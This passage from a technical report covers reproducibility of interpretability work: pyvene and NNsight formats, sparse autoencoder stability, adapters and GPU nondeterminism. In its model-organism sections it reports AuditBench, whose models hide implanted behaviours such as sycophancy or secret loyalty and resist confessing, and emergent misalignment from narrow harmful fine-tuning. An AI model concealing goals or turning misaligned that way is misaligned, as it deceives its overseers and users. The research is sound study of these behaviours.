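Recording pyvene's version number would help too, but both files instead record the version of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models (4.36.2 in the older file and 4.39.3 in the newer one). This is probably because pyvene's configuration class inherits its saving methods from Transformers' class for model configurations, as Stanford NLP's newer documentation shows. It also inherits much that is unrelated to interventions, including functions for checking how a model encodes token positions. A change to Transformers could therefore affect how pyvene reads its files.

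A saved intervention can fail to load. In April 2024, PinetreePantry (2024) reported in *Saving and reloading a ReftModel throws an error* that a saved pyreft model would not load again. Pyreft is a library for trained interventions that uses pyvene, and the error arose in pyvene's code for reading configurations. The developers closed the report after 13 comments. This error was obvious, but a list read in the wrong order might load without raising one.

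The later of the two Hugging Face files depends on pyreft in another way. It gives the type of intervention as `pyreft.interventions.LoreftIntervention`, so pyvene alone can't load it. The file contains the layer (15), the size of the subspace (4) and the length of the model's vectors (4,096), but not the formula. The formula is in pyreft's code, so if pyreft's developers changed it, the same file would describe a different intervention.

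Component names can also change meaning. pyvene accepts direct paths into the network's code and general names such as `mlp_output`, which it looks up in a table for each kind of model. If a model isn't in the table, the user adds an entry in her own program, as Wu does for the language model Flan-T5. A recipient whose version of pyvene lacks that entry has to add it too.

Direct paths don't need a table, but they depend on how someone loaded the model. Wu's tutorial reads the same attention weights in GPT-2 twice. The path begins with `h[10]` when the model is loaded through pyvene's own function and with `transformer.h[10]` when it is loaded through NNsight, but the results match.

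### Recording a program as a graph

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., ICLR 2025) describes a system in which a researcher writes an experiment in Python and the NNsight library records the operations before running any of them. This record, called an intervention graph, has a node for each operation and links that pass the result of one operation to another. Getter nodes read activations from the model and setter nodes write them back, much like pyvene's two kinds of hooks. The researcher can place any calculations she needs between them.

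For the GPT-2 example, with the score of " Madrid" minus the score of " Rome" as the metric, the graph would look roughly like this:

| Node | Operation | Input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Getter: read the layer 0 MLP output | The running model |
| 2 | Set entries 10 to 12 at position 3 to zero | Node 1 |
| 3 | Setter: write the layer 0 MLP output | Node 2 |
| 4 | Getter: read the scores for the next token | The running model |
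| 5 | Subtract the score of " Rome" from that of " Madrid" | Node 4 |
| 6 | Save the result | Node 5 |

Node 2 contains the position, the dimensions and the zeros, and node 5 contains the metric. pyvene's folder has none of these. The graph includes them because the researcher can't run the experiment without them, so she doesn't have to remember to record them separately.

The graph must not contain a cycle. Suppose a researcher wants to replace the residual stream after layer 2 with its value after layer 10 in the same run. The setter at layer 2 would need the result of the getter at layer 10. But the model computes layer 10 from layer 2, so the getter would also need the result of the setter, and neither could run first. She can still do the experiment in two runs, saving the activation after layer 10 in the first and inserting it after layer 2 as an ordinary source value in the second.

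Because cycles are not allowed, there is always an order in which the nodes can run. The model computes its layers as usual, and each node runs once its inputs are available. In the table, nodes 1 to 3 run as soon as the first MLP finishes, and the remaining layers then use the altered output.

Recording the operations in advance makes some ordinary Python code difficult to use. If a researcher writes "if this activation is above 5, set it to zero", Python tries to evaluate the condition immediately, but the activation has no value until the model runs. The condition has to become an operation in the graph that the system evaluates later. Loops whose length depends on an activation raise the same problem.

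### Running it on someone else's computer

The graph consists of named operations and numbers, so NNsight could write it out as JSON and send it to another computer. It worked this way with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines. The researcher sends a graph and a prompt, and the service runs them on its copy of the model and returns the values she chose to save. The weights stay on the server, and several people can use the same copy of the model because each graph applies only to its own request.

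To try even a small pyvene package, the recipient needs a computer that can hold the whole base model. With a remote service, she needs only the graph. She also can't attach it to a slightly different download of the weights by mistake, as long as the service keeps hosting the version that the original team used. If the service switches to another revision, the same file may give her different results.

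pyvene's developers have tried to combine the two systems. Wu's tutorial describes NDIF as especially useful for very large models and shows how to pass pyvene a model that the user has loaded through NNsight. Both of his examples run GPT-2 on the user's own machine. He notes that the option for remote interventions is still under construction, and the library prints a warning that its support for NDIF is very limited. If the connection worked fully, a researcher could keep a short configuration as the permanent record and still run it on a model that is too large for her own computer.

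### The case for each

| | pyvene package | Intervention graph | Python script |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Supported types of intervention at listed sites | Any supported operations without a cycle | Anything the libraries allow |
| What a reader can see | Sites and types, but not positions, prompts or values | Every step, which can be long | Everything, if she can follow the code |
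| Safety | Readable text, but also pickle files, which can run code when someone loads them | The receiving computer can check each operation against a list | The recipient has to trust the whole script |
| Effect of library changes | Depends on the order of the fields and on class names | Depends on the graph format and the names of operations | Depends on every function the script calls |
| Dependence on a service | None after download | None for a local run; a remote run needs a host with the model | None after download |

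One argument for declarative files is that a computer can read them without running any code. A hub could list every published intervention on layer 15 of a given model, or warn a user whose base model has vectors of the wrong length. Neither is practical with scripts, because two programmers can write the same intervention in ways that look nothing alike, as Wu's two versions of the GPT-2 example show.

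Declarative files are also easier to repair than scripts. If pyvene's developers documented each version of the site list, a short program could convert every old file to the new order. No program could do this for arbitrary scripts, because a script may use any part of any library. And since a configuration describes an intervention but not how to carry it out, the developers of another library could write their own code to read it. A researcher could then run the same file in both libraries and compare the outputs, which would help find bugs in either.

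These advantages depend on a complete and stable format, and pyvene's is neither. Its files lack labels, a pyvene version and the name of the base model. Its developers could correct these faults and still save interventions as configurations. Adding the token positions, the dimensions and a reference to the source prompts would take a few more lines of text.

The argument for saving an intervention as code is stronger when the experiment involves a calculation. A configuration can store a token's index, but applying a rule such as "the last token of the country's name" to new prompts requires a program. A configuration format could offer a fixed set of rules, but researchers would soon need others.

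Many experiments also use far more than one intervention. Wu and colleagues reproduced the causal tracing results for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, on a seven-token prompt. They restored three kinds of activation separately at each layer and token, which makes 3 × 48 × 7 = 1,008 interventions. The configuration changes with the layer and the kind of activation but not with the token, so saving every configuration would take 144 folders, and these would still not record the token positions. About 20 lines of code generate all the interventions, and for an experiment like this, the loop in that code describes what the researchers did more clearly than the folders would.

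New methods are also a problem for declarative files. Wu and colleagues show how to define an intervention that multiplies an activation by 0.3, a type that pyvene didn't include. The definition takes a few lines of Python and exists only there until the developers add the type to the library. The pyreft file also refers to a formula that exists only in code. In such cases the code is stored outside the configuration file, and whether the file remains usable depends on who maintains that code.

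If a function's name or default settings change, a script that calls it can stop working or, worse, give a slightly different answer. An intervention graph is less exposed to this because it contains a limited set of operations, but the recipient still needs software that can read that version of the graph. A graph is also a record of one run. If the original team used a rule to find the country's name, the graph may contain only the index that the rule produced, so a colleague who wants to try other prompts would also need the script.

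How much a team loses by saving an intervention as a configuration instead of a program depends mostly on the experiment. The honest Llama-2 adds fixed vectors at fixed sites, so a configuration file with a few more fields would describe it fully. Reproducing an interchange experiment over hundreds of prompts requires the prompts and the code that pairs them, whatever format stores the individual interventions.

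Most teams can share both a configuration and a program, because the files are small. For the GPT-2 example, a folder could contain pyvene's configuration, a text file identifying the exact base model, and a script that loads the model and configuration, applies the intervention at position 3 and prints the difference between the two scores. The team could also include the library, since the installation file for version 0.1.8 is only 74.6 kB, according to pyvene's Python Package Index page, *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*. This copy would protect the recipient from later changes to pyvene but not from changes to PyTorch or Transformers, so the team would still have to write down which versions of those it used.

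## Sharing learned vectors, autoencoders and fine-tuned variants

A configuration file or script describes how to apply a learned component, such as a direction or a sparse autoencoder, but it doesn't produce the component's values. A team could publish its training code, data and settings so that others can recompute them. This works for a steering vector that is just the difference between two average activations, because averaging the same activations gives the same vector apart from rounding. It works much less well for components whose training starts from random values.

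### Two autoencoders from one recipe

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers call these directions features or latents and hope that each one stands for a single concept. Before training, the SAE's weights start as random numbers that depend on a seed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed.

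The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, like the order of attention heads in a layer. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a unique counterpart and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which detect the features, and once on the decoder vectors, which write them back. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7.

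By this rule, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of features without a counterpart only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic test. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. If a paper made a claim about the citation feature and shared only the recipe, a colleague could follow it exactly and still have no such feature to test.

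### Later replies

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can be much more consistent than this. They report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to zero. But their score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, while Paulo and Belrose measure the share of pairs above a similarity threshold. With an average of 0.8, all the features would pass that threshold if every pair had a similarity of 0.8, but only half would if half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest 0.6.

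The two papers also rank the designs differently. On artificial data with 16 known features, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for recovering the features, while the standard design scored 0.63. Paulo and Belrose found the standard design more stable than TopK on GPT-2. In the artificial-data test, the TopK SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real language model.

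Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the unstable features mattered less individually.

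Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy similar subspaces. For example, one SAE might have the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have ⅓(2, 2, 1), ⅓(−2, 1, 2) and ⅓(1, −2, 2). Both sets span the same three dimensions, but no two features from different sets have a cosine similarity above ⅔, so none would count as shared. A claim about the whole subspace could therefore still hold after retraining, even if a claim about one of its features does not.

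The same ambiguity affects the learned matrix R in a subspace interchange. Rotating its columns within the subspace changes the numbers in the file but leaves RRᵀ, and so the intervention, unchanged. Someone who retrains R should therefore compare the new RRᵀ with the original RRᵀ instead of comparing the two R matrices.

Retraining on less data to save money makes the mismatch worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full-data versions. But for a variant of TopK, only 2% of the features matched the full-data SAE at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. In another pair of SAEs, the matching algorithm matched a feature for medical words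 with one for mathematical expressions and code.

A library update can also change the training procedure. Version 6 of SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, raised two default settings for one type of SAE, including one from 0.001 to 0.05. It also removed several options for how training starts. A script that relied on the old defaults would now train a different SAE even with the original seed.

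A result about individual features should therefore come with the trained SAE. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also advises teams to report how stable their features are across seeds, and it reports that often fewer than 50% stay the same. Other researchers can then use the shared SAE to check the original result, and the stability figure to judge whether to expect the same feature in an SAE they train themselves.

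### Two ways to intervene through an autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation h, they compute

a = σ(Eh + b) and ĥ = Da + c.

The vector a holds the feature activations, and σ sets most of them to zero. The columns of D are the feature directions d. The reconstruction ĥ is close to h but rarely equal to it, and the reconstruction error is h − ĥ.

The activation from the Spain prompt, h = (2, −1, 0, 3), can serve as an example. Suppose an SAE has three features with the directions

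- d₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½)
- d₂ = (½, −½, −½, ½)
- d₃ = (½, ½, −½, −½).

The encoder computes the component of h along each direction, subtracts 1 from the second component, and sets negative results to zero. The components are 2, 3 and −1, so a = (2, 2, 0). With c = 0, the reconstruction is 2d₁ + 2d₂ = (2, 0, 0, 2), and the error is (0, −1, 0, 1).

To switch off feature 2, a researcher can edit a and replace h with the new reconstruction. Or she can keep h and add only the change, (a′ − a)d, where a and a′ are the feature's old and new activations. Here the change is (0 − 2)d₂ = (−1, 1, 1, −1).

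| | Before the edit | After setting feature 2 to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Replace h with the reconstruction | (2, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Keep h and add only the change | (2, −1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 1, 2) |

In both columns, the two results differ by the reconstruction error, (0, −1, 0, 1). The difference is the same for any edit because the decoder is linear. Changing one feature from a to a′ changes the reconstruction by (a′ − a)d, so adding the error back to the edited reconstruction gives h + (a′ − a)d.

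Replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the network's behavior even before a feature is edited. If the researcher compares the edited run with the base model, she attributes the effect of the reconstruction error to feature 2. Comparing it with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction avoids this. Adding only the change to the original h also avoids it, but the error may contain some of the information she wants to remove. Here, h has a component of 3 along d₂, but the encoder recorded only 2. Adding only the change therefore gives (1, 0, 1, 2), which still has a component of 1 along d₂, whereas the edited reconstruction, (1, 1, 1, 1), has none.

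Reconstruction errors can be large in practice. For example, *olmo 3 7b think saes* (2026), a Hugging Face card for SAEs on a 7-billion-parameter model, lists a normalised squared error of 0.27 for its recommended SAE at layer 7. The specification therefore needs to include which of the two interventions was used. According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, setting `use_error_term` to true keeps the error when the user attaches an SAE to a model. The guide's example of zeroing feature 1000 doesn't turn this setting on, so it uses replacement.

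The choice also affects how much a team has to share. Gemma-2-2B has vectors of 2,304 numbers, so an SAE with 16,384 features holds about 75.5 million numbers, or 302 MB in 32-bit precision. A team that uses replacement has to share all of them. A researcher who always adds the same multiple of d needs only the 2,304 numbers in d. To set one feature to a chosen value while keeping the error, she also needs that feature's encoder row, its bias and any threshold, for a total of 4,610 numbers. This shortcut fails for a TopK SAE, because whether one feature is among the k largest depends on all the others.

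### What a release has to state

Gemma Scope 2 is one of the largest public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Google DeepMind released it in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the SAEs. The release illustrates what a user needs to know about a learned component.

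| What to state | In Gemma Scope 2 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and variant | Five sizes, each with separate SAEs for the pretrained and the instruction-tuned model | Both variants of a size have vectors of the same length, so the wrong SAE loads without an error |
| Site | Attention head outputs before the output matrix, MLP output after normalisation, or the residual stream after the MLP | The SAE receives the MLP output from before normalisation |
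| Layer | Counted from 0 | The SAE receives activations from the next layer |
| Width and sparsity | About 16,000 to 1 million features, with targets of 10 to 150 active at once | "Feature 1000" exists in every SAE at the site and means something different in each |
| Activation function | JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold | A program without the thresholds activates too many features |
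| Scaling of the input | None, because the stored parameters already include it | The user scales the activations twice |
| Training data and seed | Pretraining text, plus chats for the instruction-tuned models; extra seeds for selected settings | Nobody can tell whether two SAEs agree because of the data or because of a common seed |

The scaling is easy to get wrong because it depends on how the team saved the SAE. During training, McDougall and colleagues divided the activations at each site by a constant to make their mean squared length 1. Afterwards they rescaled the parameters so that users could supply unnormalised activations. For a JumpReLU SAE, multiplying both biases and the thresholds by the constant is enough. The feature activations and the reconstruction then grow by the same factor, which makes up for the missing division. If a user normalised the activations anyway, many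 features would fall below their thresholds. The card for the Olmo SAEs instead labels each SAE as raw or layer-normalised, and for the latter it names the SAELens setting that normalises activations while the model runs.

The user also has to load the base model in the right form. SAELens builds on TransformerLens, whose older loading function rewrites the weights by default. The guide warns that this may break an SAE, because most teams train SAEs on unmodified activations, and it recommends the function that leaves the weights unchanged. For Gemma 3, SAELens uses a newer interface, which the guide still marks as beta, so the record should include the versions of both libraries.

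SAELens stores some of this information with each SAE, including the names of the base model and the site, and the length of the training texts. It can also store the name Hugging Face's code uses for the site, which helps people who don't use TransformerLens. Gemma Scope 2 adds a `config.json` file to each SAE that gives the exact sparsity target, while the folder name gives the sparsity only as small, medium or large.

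Even a careful release can contain mistakes in the text that people read first. The Hugging Face card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the release for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, says that one folder holds SAEs for the 270-million-parameter pretrained model, and its example loads layer 12 from that folder. According to McDougall and colleagues, the folder should contain layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, while layer 12 is on the list for the 270-million-parameter model. Someone probably copied the text from the smaller model's card. The SAELens guide loads layer 17 instead, and uses a different name for the release. A reader who tried the card's example would probably get an error message, but if the layer had existed in both collections, she might not have noticed the mistake.

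Feature labels need a source too. Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature that describes it and gives examples of text that activates it. Its demonstration for the new collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model. The descriptions are produced separately from the SAEs and can be wrong even when the SAE is fine. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) selected labels by a different method from Neuronpedia's. With those labels, steering through SAE features worked about as well as training an adapter, far better than expected from earlier tests. A paper that reports steering with "the honesty feature" should therefore give the SAE's exact name, the feature's index, and the origin of the label.

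### A leaderboard with a fixed format

A benchmark can remove many of these choices by specifying what every team must submit. Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025) to compare methods for finding circuits and concepts in language models. Its Hugging Face leaderboard has two tracks. The submission rules come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark.

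In the circuit track, a team uploads either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component, from which the organisers can build circuits of any size. The organisers measure how faithfully each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and calculate the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. For example, if faithfulness is 0 with no components, 0.8 with half of them and 1 with all of them, the area is 0.5 × (0 + 0.8)/2 + 0.5 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.65. A method scores well if it finds small circuits that account for most of the behaviour, so a team can't improve its rank just by submitting a large circuit.

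The concept track requires a location in the model and a featurizer, a function that converts the activation there into features. The featurizer can be a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the matrix R from distributed alignment search. The organisers change the feature that supposedly holds the concept and check whether the model's output changes as expected.

The organisers run the interventions themselves, applying the same ablation method, prompts and metric to every submission. This removes the differences in settings that made earlier circuit scores hard to compare, but the ranking depends on the organisers' choices. Other researchers can run a submitted circuit only if the team makes its file public.

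Scores on the benchmark differed clearly between methods. The best methods for circuits were attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect from gradients, and methods that train a mask to decide which components to keep. For concepts, supervised featurizers, which learn from examples of the concept, did best. SAEs did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. In the later competition, featurizers trained with nonlinear functions or small neural networks improved the results substantially. Those scores are harder to interpret, because a flexible featurizer might do part of the computation that the benchmark attributes to the language model.

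The poor result for SAEs fits a wider loss of enthusiasm for them. The Google DeepMind team notes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. But the benchmark only tests whether a feature matches a concept researchers chose in advance, not whether an SAE can reveal a concept nobody was looking for. The better steering results with new labels also suggest that the choice of feature explains part of the earlier failures.

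### Low-rank adapters

For weight interventions, the most common learned component is a low-rank adapter, often called LoRA. Training keeps the original matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has m rows and n columns and the adapter has rank r, B is m by r and A is r by n. Together they hold r(m + n) numbers, compared with mn for a full update.

The ROME edit to GPT-2 XL has rank r = 1. A rank-32 adapter for the same matrix would hold 256,000 numbers, 2.5% as many as the full matrix.

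The saving is similar for a whole model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained rank-32 adapters for all the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 36 layers. The adapters for each layer's seven matrices contain about 1.66 million numbers, so the whole adapter has about 60 million. At two bytes per number, it takes up 120 MB, compared with about 6 GB for the model.

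Reconstructing the fine-tuned model from A, B and the base model also requires the scale by which the software multiplies BA. This scale is usually α/r, where α is a setting, but Haseeb and Tahir used rank-stabilised LoRA, in which it is α/√r. With their settings of α = 64 and r = 32, the usual scale would be 2 and theirs is about 11.3. If the adapter's configuration lost the rank-stabilised setting, the software would apply less than a fifth of the intended change without reporting an error.

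Two adapter files can also contain different numbers and have the same effect. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged. A researcher should compare these products to check whether two adapters are equivalent.

### Models with a known answer

Researchers also train models to have a chosen property so that others can study it or test their methods on it. They sometimes call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists share between laboratories. The trained weights are the main thing to share, since any answer key describes one particular set of weights.

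*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Transformers compiled from programs also have known circuits, but their weights look unlike those of a trained network. InterpBench instead trains a network to follow the program's steps. Ordinary interchange intervention training did not produce the correct circuits, but a stricter version succeeded by also training the components outside the circuit to have no influence.

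Because the correct circuits are known, researchers could use InterpBench to grade methods for finding them. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that don't matter, clearly beat two versions of a method that learns which parts to keep. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a faster method based on gradients. The networks are tiny, though, and each carries out only one algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same components. Success on InterpBench therefore doesn't show that a method will work on a large model, though a method that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to.

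*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to hidden behaviour in language models. The team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation, or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly, so an auditor has to discover it. The team also built an AI agent that tries to do this with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model being audited.

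The difficulty of auditing depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. Another team that implanted the same 14 behaviours in its own way could therefore produce a much easier or harder test, and its success rates would not be comparable with the published ones.

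The models for emergent misalignment differ from both because their property was unexpected. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers first saw it in models trained on insecure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced it with harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and showed that training a low-rank adapter is enough to cause it. They published the models and datasets despite the risk of misuse.

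| | What is known in advance | What the team released |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | The circuit | 86 small transformers and their circuits |
| AuditBench | The hidden behaviour, but not how the model computes it | 56 language models, the auditing agent and the evaluation framework |
| Emergent-misalignment models | The training data and the resulting behaviour, but not the mechanism | Fine-tuned language models and the training datasets |

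### What other teams did with the releases

The first Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, shows why shared files are useful and why the record that comes with them should be complete. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) used it to study whether features persist from one layer to the next, and matched features in adjacent layers without having to train hundreds of SAEs themselves. But Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the matches probably depend on this, since two SAEs that start with the same random directions may end up with similar features for that reason alone.

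Gemma Scope 2 makes this easier to check. For selected layers of each model, it includes SAEs trained with extra seeds at one combination of width and sparsity. A researcher can measure how well two SAEs with different seeds agree at the same layer, and use that as a baseline for comparisons between layers. However, the selected layers aren't adjacent, so researchers can't use the extra seeds to repeat the original comparison exactly.

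Another team, Haseeb and Tahir, also built on the emergent-misalignment release, but they reused its datasets and not its trained models. They trained one adapter on each of the three datasets and asked whether the three misaligned models rely on the same attention heads.

All three models became misaligned. On 168 prompts outside the training topics, an AI judge classified answers as misaligned but coherent 26.8% of the time for the medical model, 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model. So the shared data were enough to recreate the behaviour, though the resulting weights can't be identical to the released ones.

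Haseeb and Tahir then calculated a direction for each model, the average difference between its activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They copied the output of each of the 368 attention heads in the layers before layer 23 from the fine-tuned model into the base model. They ranked the heads by how far this moved the base model's activation towards the misaligned direction.

Heads 1 and 4 in layer 21 and head 3 in layer 18 (counting from 0) appeared in the top five for all three models. Three top fives chosen independently at random would share about 0.001 heads on average.

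To test whether the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the outputs those heads would have had in the base model. The specification for this interchange has to name two models because the source values come from a different network. The test used 144 answers per condition.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
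| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads from the base model | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads in the same layers (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

They also swapped the three common heads between the fine-tuned models. Heads from another model restored 59% to 119% of the effect that a model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. The heads, which occupy the same positions in all three models, therefore also seem to have similar functions.

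The evidence is limited because the 144 answers came from only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the paired answers that defined the directions. Each dataset had one training run, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of heads varies with the seed. All three adapters modify the same base model, which may be why the same heads appear. The models released by Turner and colleagues would allow a useful further test, because someone else trained them. A researcher could rank the heads in any of them that share this base model and check whether the same three rank highest.

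## Checking that a loaded copy behaves like the original

Someone who loads a shared vector, adapter or set of edited weights using her own hardware and software versions will often get outputs that differ slightly from the original team's. The difference may be harmless rounding, or she may have loaded a different intervened model. To tell which, she needs to know how close the outputs should be.

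### Three standards of sameness

| Standard | What has to match | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical numbers | Every bit of every output | A rewritten loading script changes nothing |
| Numbers within a tolerance | Each output, to within a stated distance | Zeroing a head lowers accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34 |
| Same conclusion | The finding, judged by a rule chosen in advance | A group of neurons matters more than random groups do |

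A loaded copy can meet the tolerance and still lead to a different conclusion, especially when two answer tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two runs of one model on the same question. In one run, the most probable next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Neither probability moved by more than 3.2 percentage points, but the answers diverged from there because the model always took the most probable token (greedy decoding).

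The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a score difference of ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, and the second pair to a difference of almost zero. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step may explain the difference between the two runs.

An intervened model can have the same problem. Suppose the original prefers "Rome" to "Madrid" by 0.05 points after an interchange, and a copy prefers "Madrid" by 0.04. The copy passes a check with a tolerance of 0.1, although its answer is different. If the base model preferred "Madrid" by 6 points, both versions support the claim that the interchange removes this preference. Neither is good evidence that the intervened model answers "Rome", because rounding determines which answer scores higher. Teams that report how many answers changed, such as 10 of 11, should therefore also share the score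 differences, which show how many answers were close.

A result can also fail a numerical check and still support the original claim. The acronym circuit's correlation of 0.72 fell outside MechEvalAgent's 5% tolerance around the reported 0.66, but both values support the claim that the circuit accounts for much of the model's output.

### Why identical files give different outputs

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

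- With the small numbers first, 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
- With 1 added second, 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016 rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In 32-bit precision, both orders give the same result here, though other sums still depend on the order.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each activation, and a graphics processor (GPU) spreads this work over many small processing units. One unit can add 100 numbers, or five units can add 20 each and combine their totals. A large batch of prompts has enough sums for every unit to compute whole ones, but a small batch would leave some units idle, so the software splits each sum among several. The GPU can therefore group the additions for the same prompt differently in a batch of 1 than in a batch of 32.

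This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. On a public server, outputs vary because other people's requests change the batch, but a researcher who controls her own machine can keep the batch fixed. Thinking Machines Lab argues that, contrary to a common view, the variation isn't caused by processing units finishing in an unpredictable order. That order can affect the results of some GPU programs, but computing a language model's outputs doesn't normally require any operation that depends on it. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical results.

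To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab ran Qwen3-235B on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 had Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". When the lab used GPU programs that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

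Hardware also changes the order. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. This table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points.

| Model and test | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
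| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 9.15 is less serious than it looks, because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. The DeepSeek model also writes long chains of reasoning, which give more chances for a near-tie. On MATH500, over 90% of its responses differed at some point between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

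Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often rounding can change a token across three types of GPU, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, switching GPUs shifted the gap between the top two scores by a median of 0.063. About 1% of token positions had a gap below 0.1. In this range, the share of positions at risk is proportional to the size of the shift, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, but only exact agreement removes them all.

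If each token has a probability p of changing, the probability that a text of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each token has a 0.3% chance of differing from the original's, roughly what these figures imply for bfloat16, the chance of at least one difference in 300 tokens is 59%. A measure such as the score of " Madrid" minus that of " Rome" needs only one pass through the model, so it should be much easier to reproduce than anything that depends on generated text.

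### Batch-invariant inference in 2026

Software is batch-invariant if a prompt's outputs are bit-for-bit identical whatever else is in the batch. The simplest way to do this is to add numbers in the same order for all batch sizes, even when another order would be faster. With Thinking Machines Lab's first batch-invariant version, 1,000 short requests took 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26.

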